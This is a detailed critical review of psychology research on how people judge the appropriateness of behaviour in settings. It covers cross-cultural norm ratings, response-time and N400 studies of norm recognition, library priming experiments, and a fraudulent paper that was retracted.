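Eriksson and colleagues used different pairs of concerns for the two parts of their analysis. For the average ratings of the 15 acts, they added the share of people who named vulgarity to the share who named inconsiderateness. This sum explained 72% of the variance, though with only 15 acts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 90%. For acts in particular situations, they added the shares for inconsiderateness and lacking sense, and this sum explained 89%.

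The 89% isn't quite a measure of the interaction, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a few concerns account for it. The researchers subtracted each act's average from its ratings, but not each situation's average. In the invented grid, running in the library would count as −3.5, but only −2.25 of that comes from the pairing. The other −1.25 comes from libraries being strict in general. Part of the 89% may therefore come from the concerns predicting how much stricter a funeral is than a party. Subtracting both averages would have been a better test.

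A bigger problem is how the survey measured the concerns. If 80 out of 100 people say that no one would disapprove of eating in a park, at most 20 can name a concern about it. If only five say so about cursing at a funeral, up to 95 can name one. The concerns therefore add up to more when more people expect disapproval, and an appropriateness rating measures nearly the same thing as that expectation. Some of the 72% and the 89% must come from this overlap.

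Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a measure that avoids most of the overlap. They calculated the share of people who chose "vulgar" among only those who had named one of the three concerns. That share describes what kind of problem people see, regardless of how many see one. They used it to study which norms language models estimate well, but a similar measure could show how well the type of concern predicts the ratings. I expect the figures would fall, though it is hard to guess by how much.

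### Differences between countries and over time

If judgements depend on general concerns, people in different societies should see the same problems in the same acts, and differ mainly in how much those problems bother them. Eriksson and colleagues found roughly this. They split the societies into two halves by their moral values and compared the concerns people named for the 150 pairings. The responses of the two halves correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. The order of the pairings from least to most appropriate was also similar everywhere, and ratings varied much more between situations than between societies.

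The remaining differences were related to what the researchers call individualistic morality, which they measured with nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies that gave more weight to protecting individuals, and less to loyalty, authority and purity, had more permissive norms overall. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point was associated with ratings about 0.28 higher, so the whole range corresponds to about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. People in the more individualistic societies were especially tolerant of vulgar acts, but relatively strict about acts that were inconsiderate or lacked sense.

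The extra strictness about acts that lack sense almost vanished once the researchers accounted for how common each act was in its setting. People in individualistic societies seem to judge unusual behaviour more harshly, and behaviour that lacks sense is usually unusual. Someone who finds it odd to read a newspaper at the movies may be reasoning that it makes little sense to read in the dark, but may also just be remembering that nobody does it.

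None of the samples was nationally representative. Eriksson and colleagues (2026) report that, on average, 70% of the participants in a society were students. The averages for students alone almost exactly matched those for all participants, but this is only weakly reassuring because most participants were students. The samples' values, such as belief in God, matched representative surveys fairly well (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85), which is more reassuring.

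Eriksson and colleagues measured change over time by comparing their ratings with those that Gelfand's group had collected between 2000 and 2003. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies of the main comparison, by 0.56 points on average. Average ratings also rose for listening to music on headphones (0.48), eating (0.28) and reading a newspaper (0.20), and fell for flirting (0.34), arguing (0.31) and laughing out loud (0.19). The changes were small, and acts that people considered inappropriate twenty years earlier were still considered inappropriate.

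The researchers had predicted that norms would loosen overall and for vulgar acts in particular, but become stricter for inconsiderate ones. Norms did loosen very slightly overall and become stricter for inconsiderate acts, but they also became stricter for vulgar acts, contrary to the prediction. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a way of making others uncomfortable, and therefore as a kind of harm. That could be true, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. If vulgarity can count as impurity when norms loosen and as harm when they tighten, the theory is compatible with either result.

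Changes in what is common don't fully explain changes in what is acceptable either. Headphones are much more common than they were in 2000 and printed newspapers are rarer, but both became more acceptable.

### Whether a good prediction shows how people judge

Even if better measures confirmed that a few concerns predict nearly all the ratings, that wouldn't mean people consult those concerns when they judge. An engineer could predict most speed limits from the width of the road and the number of children nearby, but drivers just read the sign. Similarly, communities may have come to discourage noise in libraries because it disturbs readers, and each member may now simply remember the norm.

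Much of this research is about where norms come from. Eriksson and colleagues present their 2023 study as a contribution to theories of how norms emerge and change. They argue that some judgments are direct, because otherwise the effects of acts could not have shaped the norms. This argument is sound, but it requires only that a few people judge directly, or that people did so in the past.

Each figure in these analyses also averages the answers of dozens or thousands of people, so a strong correlation across 150 pairings could arise even if no individual weighed one concern against another. To find out whether people do this, researchers would need to look at individuals and check whether someone who finds an act more inconsiderate than most people do also rates it as less appropriate, though even that would not show which judgement came first.

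People may well decide that an act is wrong and then look for a reason. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), appropriateness often feels obvious to people who can't explain it, and moral psychologists have found that people enforce norms they can't justify. In that theory, norms absorbed through repeated experience guide most everyday behaviour, and people deliberate mainly when a situation is new to them or a lot is at stake. Participants in the Global Study chose "the main problem" from three options. Someone who remembered only that you shouldn't laugh in libraries could easily have picked "inconsiderate" as the most sensible answer.

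One result suggests that the reasons people give reflect how they judge behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues asked participants how relevant each concern was when they decided whether behaviour was appropriate, and compared the answers with how strongly each concern predicted the ratings in that society. For inconsiderateness, the two correlated at 0.84 across 71 societies. Where people said that considerateness mattered more to them, inconsiderate acts received lower ratings. The correlations were much weaker for vulgarity (0.37) and lacking sense (0.25). The evidence that people actually use a concern is therefore strongest for inconsiderateness, although the correlation could also arise if societies teach their members both stricter norms and the habit of explaining them by consideration for others.

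The choice of acts favours this view, much as the choice of scenes favoured the other one. Malle's group picked eight very different places, which made the norms look specific. Eriksson and colleagues included only everyday acts that people could do almost anywhere, which ruled out acts such as checking out a library book. They also left out clearly obligatory acts. Prescriptions are about obligatory acts, and they were the norms that people listed most distinctively for each scene. A rating can't easily capture obligation, since drinking water and paying the bill might both score 9 in a restaurant, though a customer only has to pay the bill.

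General concerns are also more useful for ruling acts out than for suggesting them. A newcomer to a library who wants to be considerate can work out from that concern alone that they shouldn't shout, but not that they need to take a book to the desk before leaving with it.

### Judgements that could separate the two views

The simplest way to distinguish between the views would be to keep the setting but remove the people who might mind. Laughing out loud in an empty library should seem nearly as acceptable as in a park if people judge by concerns, but still wrong if they retrieve a norm attached to libraries. The Global Study named each situation without specifying who else was there, so its main results can't distinguish between the views. Results from five further contexts in the survey, which described the person acting or the bystanders, may come closer, but Eriksson and colleagues set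 them aside for a later report.

Unfamiliar settings would provide another test, since only people who rely on stored norms should have trouble judging what is appropriate there. *Can the Identity of a Behavior Setting Be Perceived Through Patterns of Joint Action?* describes a partial version of this test. People watched animations that showed only how the participants in a setting moved, then rated how appropriate various activities would be there. After an animation of a basketball game, they rated reading a book 1.70 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, far below the other four activities.

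The viewers evidently didn't need to see a gym or a hoop, but they may have recognised some kind of game from the movement and remembered what people do at games. In a stricter version, researchers would ask viewers to name the setting and look separately at the ratings of those who couldn't. If those ratings were as consistent as everyone else's, that would support the view that people rely on general concerns.

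Comparing typical and untypical examples of the same setting could also help test this view. A library with a café and hardly any books on view looks less like a library, but it still has readers to disturb. Stored norms should come to mind less readily there, while concern for the readers should be the same. *The Search for Predictable Settings* offers some support for the first prediction. People agreed more about what they would do in situations that were more typical of their kind, and memory tests suggested that people store prototypes of situations. Greater constraint also increased agreement. But these were predictions of what people would do, which may not match what they think anyone should do.

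Norms that seem to protect nobody are the hardest to explain by general concerns. Eriksson and colleagues give the example of sex in public, which is pleasurable and, by their measures, no worse for bystanders than other noisy physical acts, yet the norms against it are very strong. They also mention food taboos, which differ between societies for no obvious practical reason. They accept that such norms need additional explanations, but expect those explanations to have limited scope.

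The Global Study added vulgarity to the list of concerns, but this accounts for public sex only in a sense. A stranger could hear that something is loud but would have to learn from the community what counts as vulgar. The "general concern" of vulgarity therefore looks a good deal like a stored norm that applies almost everywhere.

Other accounts allow for arbitrary rules. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions suggests it, meaning that people customarily encourage or discourage it. The definition does not require the behaviour to help or harm anyone. People could learn to stand on one side of an escalator, or to take off their hats in one place of worship and cover their heads in another, just from how others react.

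Researchers could compare the two kinds of rule by teaching people the customs of an invented club. One rule might forbid talking outside a room where members sleep, and another might require everyone to come in by the left-hand door. People who had never heard the rules should guess the one about talking but not the one about the door. The experimenter would then tell those who had learned both rules that nobody sleeps in the room any more. They should stop objecting to talk outside it straight away if they judge by general concerns, but go on objecting for a while if they rely on memory, much as they would to someone using the wrong door.

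## What response times show

Listing norms and rating acts both give people time to think, so neither task shows whether a scene's norms had come to mind before anyone asked. Malle's group therefore ran a second experiment with the same eight scenes. People answered yes or no to one act at a time while a computer recorded how long they took. Sarathy and colleagues published the results for permissions in 2017, and Malle and colleagues published the full results in 2021.

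### The timed recognition task

The researchers recruited 360 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one norm type. People in the prescription group answered either "Are you supposed to do this here?" or "Should you do this here?" Permission questions used "allowed" or "permitted", and prohibition questions used "not allowed" or "forbidden". Each person saw four scenes, one at a time. The picture stayed on the screen above the question while 14 acts appeared one by one in random order. The person pressed one key for yes or another for no, which brought up the next act. There was no time limit and no feedback.

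People in the listing task had often named seven of the acts for that scene and norm type (local acts) and the other seven for other scenes (nonlocal acts). For the library, the nonlocal permissions were eating (from the beach), walking (the cave), listening (the boardroom), filling boxes (the vegetable harvest), washing hands (the restroom), running (the jogging path) and talking (the restaurant).

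Taking the nonlocal acts from other scenes' lists was sensible because a phrase that takes a long time to read then slows down answers of both kinds. "Running," for example, is local on the jogging path and nonlocal in the library. The local and nonlocal sets aren't perfectly balanced, because the researchers had to leave some acts out and reuse others.

Of the 360 people, 350 finished. The researchers discarded answers that took less than 400 or more than 5,000 milliseconds (ms), and removed 11 people who had given mostly such answers. They removed another 17 who had said yes to five or fewer of the 28 local acts they saw, judging that these people had misunderstood the task or weren't cooperating. This left 322. Other cut-offs for the response times gave the same results.

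Removing the 17 people is harder to justify than the time limits, because it selects people by their answers. It can't have changed the overall results much, but it may have mattered for prohibitions. "Are you not allowed to do this here?" is awkward to answer, because "no" can mean "no, you're not". People who consistently read it that way would have rejected nearly all the local prohibitions and been removed from the analysis, while those who hesitated between the two readings would have stayed in and answered slowly. The paper doesn't report how many of the 17 were in each group.

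### How people answered, and how fast

| Norm type | "Yes" to local acts | "Yes" to nonlocal acts | Time to say "yes", local | Time to say "yes", nonlocal | Time to say "no", all acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptions | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms | 1,443 ms |
| Permissions | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,715 ms |
| Prohibitions | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms | 1,779 ms |

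People accepted local prescriptions 243 ms sooner than nonlocal ones, and local permissions 223 ms sooner. But local prohibitions took 148 ms longer to accept than nonlocal ones.

Across all three norm types, people rejected nonlocal acts in 1,552 ms on average and local acts in 1,738 ms. The local average is based on relatively few answers, because someone in the prescription group typically rejected only one or two of the 28 local acts.

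Yes rates varied between scenes. In the 2017 results, people accepted local permissions 99% of the time for both the library and the jogging path, but they accepted nonlocal ones 43% of the time for the library and 75% for the path. One would expect this difference if people are allowed to do fewer things in a library than on a jogging path.

Sarathy and colleagues described recognition of the local permissions as fast, at about 1,100 ms. It's hard to know what to compare that with. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) analysed an experiment in which 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later. Those choices took about 1,200 ms, although the amounts and delays varied, so people are unlikely to have had the answers stored. The tasks differ in many ways (each person made 216 choices, so they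 had a lot of practice), but a response time of about a second is compatible with working out an answer rather than recalling it.

### Telling local acts from nonlocal ones

A high yes rate can be misleading, because someone who pressed "yes" every time would accept all the local acts without distinguishing them from nonlocal ones. Psychologists deal with this using a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). They convert each yes rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. In this task, d′ is the z-score for local acts minus the z-score for nonlocal acts, so someone who accepts both equally often scores 0, however often they say yes.

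For prohibitions, the yes rates of 0.83 and 0.68 have z-scores of 0.954 and 0.468, so d′ is 0.486. Malle and colleagues reported 0.50. The same calculation for prescriptions gives 1.62, but they reported 1.44. Their figure is probably lower because they calculated d′ for each person and then averaged. A person who accepts all 28 local acts has a yes rate of 100%, which corresponds to an infinite z-score, so researchers have to substitute a slightly lower rate, which lowers d′. For permissions, Sarathy and colleagues reported 1.49, almost exactly the value calculated from the overall rates of 97.2% and 66.1%.

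People therefore distinguished local from nonlocal acts much less well when the question was about prohibitions. Malle and colleagues argued that the low d′ shows "genuine difficulties discriminating" between the two kinds. They were responding to the possibility that people accept nonlocal prohibitions because those prohibitions do apply, as about half of the prohibitions in the listing task had appeared for more than one scene.

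That reply doesn't work, because d′ was designed for tasks with right answers. In a memory test, a "yes" to a word that wasn't on the studied list is a mistake, but in the norm task a "yes" to a nonlocal act may be correct. Suppose people had listed littering for the beach and the researchers then showed it with the library. Everyone who answered that littering is forbidden in a library would be right, and each of those answers would lower d′. Since d′ is calculated from the two yes rates, it can't be used to tell why one of them is high. The researchers would need an independent answer key, for instance from a separate group who judged, without time pressure, whether each prohibition applies in each scene.

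Malle and colleagues also reported a measure of bias, on which 1 is neutral and lower values mean a person is readier to say yes. It averaged 0.37 for prescriptions and 0.71 for prohibitions, and they concluded that people were less "generous" with prohibitions. But this measure moves towards 1 when people discriminate poorly, so at least part of the difference follows from the low d′ for prohibitions.

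### Two processes

Malle's group had expected a different result for prohibitions. In their theory, a scene activates its prescriptions and permissions immediately, but people retrieve a prohibition only once they consider the act it forbids. People should therefore respond no faster to local prohibitions than to nonlocal ones.

The response times fit the retrieval account better than the researchers' summary suggests. A "yes" to a nonlocal prohibition took only 44 ms longer than a "yes" to a nonlocal prescription, although they wrote that retrieval slows all decisions about prohibitions. The small difference makes sense on their account, because people have to retrieve nonlocal prescriptions too. The three times for nonlocal acts (1,330, 1,318 and 1,374 ms) are close together, as they should be if all three answers need the same extra step, and the times for local prescriptions and permissions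 are well below them. Only the local prohibitions don't fit, since they took 1,522 ms when they should have taken about as long as the nonlocal acts.

Malle and colleagues were surprised by this reversal and had no ready explanation for it. They reported that in a replication with entirely new scenes, still under way in 2021, people were equally slow to accept local and nonlocal prohibitions. If that result holds, the reversal was probably peculiar to the original scenes, and the two-process account is more plausible.

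A possible explanation is that the two sets contained different kinds of prohibitions. The nonlocal prohibitions that people accepted may mostly have been ones that apply almost everywhere, which are easy to confirm. The local ones may have included more with exceptions, such as the ban on eating in a library, which might not apply if the library has a café. However, people accepted local prohibitions more often overall, which suggests that they had less doubt about them. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because a yes rate of 68% could mean moderate doubt about every prohibition, or near-unanimous acceptance of some and rejection of others.

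The slow rejections of permissions also need explaining, because people *accepted* permissions as quickly as prescriptions. Malle and colleagues suggest that denying that an act is permitted amounts to saying it is prohibited, and that thinking about prohibitions is slow. By the same reasoning, rejecting a prohibition amounts to permitting the act, so it should be quick, but these were the slowest answers of all. They could reply that the question had already made people think about a prohibition, but then the explanation would fit nearly any result.

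If people decide whether an act is forbidden only after considering it, they might be retrieving a stored norm, as Malle and colleagues assume, or working out who would object. The second explanation accounts for a slow answer at least as well. General concerns are more useful for ruling acts out than for suggesting them, so people may remember what to do in a library and work out most of what not to do there. The task can't distinguish this from slow retrieval.

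### Whether the word "not" caused the delay

The negation in "not allowed" might have slowed the prohibition group, so the researchers gave part of the group "forbidden" instead, as they had in the listing task. Answers to "not allowed" took about 100 ms longer than answers to "forbidden", but both were substantially slower than answers to any of the wordings for prescriptions and permissions.

If about half the group answered each version, the negation added roughly 50 ms to the group's average. That would account for the whole 44 ms gap between nonlocal prohibitions and nonlocal prescriptions but very little of the 435 ms gap between the local ones, so the reply holds for local norms.

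The two wordings may differ in more than the negation, though. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle reports four studies in which people consistently distinguished between expressions for different grades of prohibition, such as "frowned upon". "Forbidden" sounds stronger than "not allowed", which may make it easier or harder to apply. It is also a negative idea even without the word "not", since forbidding something means saying that people may not do it. A fairer comparison might ask about permissions in a negative form too, or whether an act is "against the rules here".

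### Clear-cut acts

The main result is that people were faster to accept local prescriptions and permissions, which Malle and colleagues take as a sign that the scene had already activated these norms. But the researchers chose the local acts because many people had listed them. Those acts are likely to be the most typical of the scene and the least in doubt, so people would confirm them quickly even without prior activation, just as they confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is.

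Krajbich and colleagues show how much the strength of people's preferences can affect response times. In one experiment, 25 people made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with somebody else. Selfish choices typically took 2,822 ms and generous ones 3,100 ms, but the amounts on offer happened to favour selfishness, and people chose the selfish option 64% of the time. The difference in speed disappeared when the researchers compared choices in which people's preferences were equally strong, so it doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive and generosity takes thought. In a further experiment, they varied how much it cost people to contribute to a group, and could thereby reproduce, remove or reverse an earlier finding that cooperative people respond faster.

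In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on that paper, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) identify the alternative explanation as sequential sampling. In these models, a person gathers evidence for each answer until one is far enough ahead, which happens sooner when the evidence points strongly one way than when it is mixed. A single process can therefore produce both fast and slow answers.

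In the norm task, participants accepted local prescriptions 95% of the time and nonlocal ones 51% of the time. The second rate suggests that many of the nonlocal acts were borderline cases. Sequential sampling models predict slower answers for borderline cases, so they would predict faster answers for local prescriptions even if looking at the scene had activated nothing. The difference in speed should also be smaller for prohibitions, whose yes rates are closer together, though the models wouldn't obviously predict a reversal.

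In Malle's favour, his group predicted in advance that local prescriptions would be faster and that local prohibitions would not. Krajbich and colleagues themselves distinguish predicting that an automatic process will be fast from concluding that a process is automatic because it was fast. A successful prediction supports a theory, but less strongly when a simpler explanation predicts most of the same pattern.

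The researchers could check this with their existing data. On the jogging path, people accepted 75% of the nonlocal permissions on average, so they probably accepted one or two of them almost unanimously. Comparing only those acts with equally unanimous local ones would remove most of the difference in difficulty. If people still responded about 200 ms faster to the local acts, prior activation would be a much more convincing explanation.

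### What changed along with the norm type

Another weakness of the comparison between prescriptions and prohibitions is that the two groups answered different questions about different acts. For the library, the prescription group was asked whether they were allowed to read, study or sit there, while the prohibition group judged acts that people had listed as not allowed. The difference in speed could come from either the questions or the acts.

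Permitted acts are usually things that people do in a place, and prohibited acts usually aren't. A picture of a library may therefore help people recognise "reading" by association, as "bread" helps them recognise "butter", without any norm being involved. "Shouting" has no such link to libraries. The scene would then speed up responses to prescriptions and permissions but not to prohibitions, which is the pattern that Malle's group explained by two processes.

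Some prohibited acts are strongly linked to a place, and these would provide a good test. For example, people associate public restrooms with writing on the walls, even though it's forbidden. If people confirmed that ban as fast as they confirm that one is supposed to wash one's hands there, the association between act and place would explain most of the difference in response times. If they were still slower to confirm the ban, that would be much stronger evidence for the two-process account. Another test would be whether the prohibition group takes longer to say that reading in the library isn't forbidden than the permission group takes to say that it's allowed.

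The local acts for a scene are also related to each other. The library's include reading, studying, learning and checking out a book, whereas its nonlocal acts came from seven different scenes. Someone who has just answered "studying" may find "reading" easier because of the previous word rather than the picture. Repetition has the opposite effect, since people saw some nonlocal acts with more than one scene and should have read them faster the second time. It is unclear how far these effects cancel out. The researchers could avoid both by analysing only the first act for each scene, which would leave about 1,300 answers, or some 430 per norm type.

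### From seeing a scene to having its norms

Even without these problems, the response times would measure how long people took to answer after an *act* appeared, and by then the picture had usually been visible for a while. At about 1.3 seconds per answer, a participant had been looking at the library for roughly 17 seconds when the fourteenth act appeared. The results would look much the same whether the norms had become active a tenth of a second or three seconds after the picture appeared.

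People recognise the setting itself very quickly. According to *Navigational affordances emerge stably with brief stimulus exposure*, earlier experiments found that people can tell a lake from a beach after seeing a picture for only 50 to 100 ms. After about 34 ms, they can judge with 75% accuracy whether they could move through the scene. Recognition takes longer than these exposure times because the brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears, but that still leaves enough time for norms to become active within the first second.

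Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues (2026), in *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex*, offer a model for measuring how quickly people bring a setting's norms to mind. They showed 72 people pictures of scenes for 33, 66, 132, 264 or 528 ms, or without a time limit, and asked them to identify possible routes out. People could pick out some routes after the shortest exposures, but their answers became robust only at about 132 ms. Recordings of brain activity from another 14 people contained information about the routes roughly 110 ms after a picture appeared. Norms may well take longer, because they aren't visible in a picture the way routes are.

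An experiment on norms would need to vary the interval between the start of the picture and the start of the act, as well as how long the picture is shown. Each trial might show a new scene and then a single act, starting 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 ms after the picture. Nearly everyone should accept both the local and the nonlocal acts, so that neither set is harder to judge. When the picture and the act appear together, the scene has had no time to activate its norms. If scenes activate their norms, the speed advantage for local acts should grow with the interval and then level off, and the interval at which it levels off would indicate how long activation takes. If local acts are faster only because they're more clear-cut, the advantage should be about the same at every interval.

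A picture of a place might also bring to mind what people usually do there without bringing to mind its norms. To check for this, some participants should answer a different question about the same acts, such as whether people often do them there. The response times would be evidence about norms in particular only if the picture sped up answers to the norm question more than answers to the other question.

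Researchers could also adapt the listing task by flashing a picture of a library and asking people to list its norms. In *Actions at a glance*, Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025) similarly had people freely report what they recognised, to study the time course of recognising actions, objects and scenes. The adapted task would show how much of a scene people need to see to list its norms, although they would still have unlimited time to think afterwards.

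### Brain responses to acts that break a norm

No study seems to have measured how long people take to bring a setting's norms to mind after seeing it. The closest work uses electrodes on the scalp to record the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 ms after a person encounters something that doesn't fit what came before. In *When norm violations are spontaneously detected* (Salvador, Mu and colleagues, 2020), American students read the name of a place and then saw a picture of it. Two seconds later, an act appeared on top of the picture. The students later rated how much the act violated the norms of that place.

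Each of the 34 acts appeared in a place where it was normal, a place where it was a weak violation and a place where it was a strong one. Cycling, for instance, appeared with a bike lane, a sidewalk and a freeway. Any difference between the conditions therefore had to come from the combination of act and place, not the act alone. Malle's experiment had this control only in part.

*Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations* (Salvador, Lam and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure with larger samples, analysing recordings from 197 European American and 178 Japanese students. The brain response to violations, the N400, peaked about 430 ms after the act appeared. That is well under half the time people in Malle's task took to press a key, which suggests that much of a 1,100 ms response time goes on choosing and making the response. The N400 was no larger for strong violations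 than for weak ones, although students rated the strong ones as clearly worse. People seem to detect early that something doesn't fit, and may judge how bad it is later.

The response, labelled the "norm-violation N400", also did not reliably follow norm violations. In the 2020 study, some students were first shown words such as "friend" and "together", flashed too briefly to notice. The response was weak among the 47 students who were not shown these words. In the 2025 study, the average response was practically zero among the 150 Japanese students who did not carry certain variants of a dopamine receptor gene. Those students still rated the violations as severe, so people can evidently judge that an act breaks a norm without showing this response. The gene's role is uncertain because only 28 Japanese students carried the variants.

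*Influence of perceived social support on detection of social norm violation* describes the N400 as a marker for unexpected stimuli as well as socially incongruent ones, so it isn't specific to norms either. Cycling on a freeway is against the rules, but people also rarely see it. Testing acts that are unusual but break no rule, such as doing a jigsaw on a beach, would show how much of the response is surprise.

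These experiments have the same limitation as Malle's as a measure of how quickly a scene brings its norms to mind. Participants saw the name of the place for one second, a fixation cross for three quarters of a second, and the picture for two seconds before the act appeared. They had known the setting for up to 3.75 seconds by then, and they knew that a question about norms was coming. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure activation if they left out the name and gradually shortened the time between the picture and the act, to see when the response to a violation arrives later or disappears.

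## Whether norms come to mind when nobody asks about them

The listing task and the timed recognition task both include questions about norms. Someone who reads "What are you supposed to do here?" under a picture of a library may think of silence only because of the question. When Malle's group instead asked what came to mind, the answers were very different from prescriptions. But a norm can become more accessible in memory without anyone mentioning it, and Aarts and Dijksterhuis used their word recognition task to detect this.

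### Recognising words after seeing a library

In the first experiment, 50 undergraduates looked at a picture on a computer screen for 30 seconds, expecting questions about it later. One group saw a library and was told it would have to go there after the experiment. A second group saw a railway platform and also expected to go to the place shown. A third group saw the library but did not expect to go there. Neither picture showed any people, and the instructions never named the places.

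The students then did the word recognition task, which they thought was unrelated. It had 12 real words and 12 nonsense words. Four of the real words were about silence (the Dutch words for "silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper"). The other eight, such as "large" and "begin", had nothing to do with either place.

| Average response time | Expected to visit the station | Only looked at the library | Expected to visit the library |
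| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words about silence | 578 ms | 568 ms | 524 ms |
| Other words | 562 ms | 566 ms | 553 ms |

Students who expected to visit the library recognised the silence words 54 ms sooner than those bound for the station, and 44 ms sooner than those who had only looked at the library. They were also slightly faster with the other words, so it is fairer to compare silence words with other words within each group. Students bound for the library recognised silence words 29 ms faster than other words, while those bound for the station were 16 ms slower with silence words, and those who had only looked at the library were 2 ms slower.

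Nobody had mentioned silence or good behaviour before the task, so this is evidence that a norm can come to mind unprompted. It is much weaker evidence that the norm comes to mind quickly, because half a minute is long enough to think "I'll have to be quiet in there", and even to work that out from the fact that people will be reading. Afterwards, the students saw no connection between the picture and the word task, but they could have thought about having to be quiet without connecting that thought to the words.

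It is also unclear whether the picture activated a norm or just a fact about libraries. People associate "library" with "quiet" much as they associate "bread" with "butter", whether or not anyone demands quiet. Aarts and Dijksterhuis considered whether planning a visit simply activates more of what people know about a place, and replied that looking at the picture without planning a visit had no effect. That shows the plan mattered, but not that it brought norms in particular to mind. If the task had included words like "book" and "shelf", they could have checked whether the plan sped up responses to those words just as much.

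### Quieter voices and tidier tables

The second experiment tested whether the picture also changed what people did. Another 69 students were divided among the same three conditions and then read ten words aloud into a headset microphone, supposedly to help engineers design communication systems. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels on average, compared with 84.5 for those who expected to visit the station and 84.6 for those who had only looked at the library. The drop was less than half the 3.2-decibel difference between men and women in the same experiment. Differences in mood or arousal didn't explain the drop.

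These students were sitting alone in a laboratory cubicle, with no readers to disturb. If they were judging how to behave by who would mind, they had no reason to lower their voices yet. A stored link between libraries and quiet could explain why they did so before they were in a library. If this result is real, it therefore supports the stored-norms view more clearly than the word recognition result does.

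The third experiment, on table manners, began by measuring how strongly each student linked an exclusive restaurant with behaving well. A picture of the restaurant appeared for 400 ms, and 100 ms later a word such as "well-mannered" or "tidy" replaced it. The students said whether the word described how one should behave there. Aarts and Dijksterhuis took a faster "yes" as a sign of a stronger link.

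A month later, 42 of the students came back for what they believed were separate studies. Some saw the picture of the restaurant again and others saw the station, and all expected to visit the place in the picture. They then sat at a clean table and ate a crumbly biscuit while a hidden camera recorded them. Two people who didn't know which picture each student had seen counted how often the student cleared away crumbs. The 40 who finished the task did so an average of 1.79 times after seeing the restaurant and 0.60 times after seeing the station.

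In the restaurant group, students who had said "yes" faster the month before tended to clean more, with a correlation of −0.65 between response time and clearing crumbs. In the station group the correlation was only −0.10, so quick responders are probably not just tidier people. Both figures are imprecise. With about 20 students in the restaurant group, the true correlation there could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to −0.85.

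This experiment also isn't a clean test of whether norms come to mind when nobody asks about them. The students had already answered four questions about how to behave in that restaurant, and before each one they saw the picture they were shown again a month later. The picture may have reminded some of them of the questions. The students shown the station picture had answered the same questions but got no such reminder.

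### Having a reason to think of the norm

Aarts and Dijksterhuis concluded that a place automatically activates a norm when a person both has the goal of going there and strongly associates the place with the behaviour the norm prescribes. They call this automatic because the students intended only to visit the library, and the thought of silence came as a by-product.

The need for a goal is a problem for the simplest version of the stored-norms view, in which recognising a library is enough to make its norms available. But the evidence that looking alone has no effect is weak. With about 17 students per group, the students who looked at the library could plausibly have been anywhere from 30 ms slower to 50 ms faster at recognising the silence words, as a result of looking, than if they had seen the station. The experiment gives stronger evidence that planning a visit adds something.

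Malle's experiments can't settle this, because the word "here" in the questions and the roles in the listing task both put people in the position of someone in the place. The norms they listed may occur to a person with business in the library but not to someone who sees it from a bus. The difference often doesn't matter in ordinary life, since most people who enter a library mean to be there.

Only the restaurant experiment provides evidence for the second condition, a strong association. Aarts and Dijksterhuis suggest that people with a weak association need a conscious reminder, and they use this idea to reinterpret the littering experiment by Cialdini and colleagues. They speculate that the students in the mailroom didn't strongly associate public places with tidiness and needed to see a piece of watermelon on a clean floor to think of the norm. None of their experiments tests this explanation.

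The association apparently didn't depend on how often people visited the setting. Students who had been to the library more often in the past month didn't lower their voices more, and the restaurant picture seemed to have the same effect however often students had eaten in such places. Aarts and Dijksterhuis infer that people can learn a setting's norms from others without much practice. This would help explain how people in the listing task could name norms for caves and vegetable farms. However, all the students in the library experiment had visited a library at least once that month. Ten of the 40 students in the restaurant experiment hadn't been to an exclusive restaurant in that time, but they may well have been to one before.

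In a follow-up paper, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments*, Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers (2003) again showed people a picture of a library, gave some of them the goal of visiting it, and used the word recognition task. In one experiment they measured how much each person tended to conform to social norms, and in the other they primed conformity by using an earlier task to bring it to mind. Expecting to visit the library made the norm of quiet more accessible in both experiments, but this depended on the person's tendency to conform being active.

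This is the best evidence from the library studies that people are bringing a norm to mind. Whether a person cares about fitting in should matter if they remember that other people expect them to be quiet, but not if "quiet" comes to mind only because libraries are quiet places. The paper also repeats the main word recognition result, though with the same method and two of the same researchers.

### Fraud and failed replications

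No other laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the library experiments. One paper that looked like independent support, *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008), is unusable because investigators at the University of Groningen determined that it was fraudulent. It had reported that libraries and restaurants make norms seem more important when people plan to go there, and also when the place contains people or traces of them, such as a glass of wine on a table. The investigators found many duplicated cases in the data and strong indications that somebody had manipulated and faked the datasets. Diederik Stapel had managed the data collection and passed the results to Joly, who had collected only a small part herself.

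The paper can't count as evidence for or against anything it reported, which leaves two useful questions open. The first is whether a scene activates norms more strongly when there are people in it. The library experiments didn't test this because their pictures showed no people. The second is how specific the activation is, because the paper also reported effects on norms unrelated to the place shown. If seeing a library made people more concerned about norms in general, that would be a different process from retrieving the norms of libraries.

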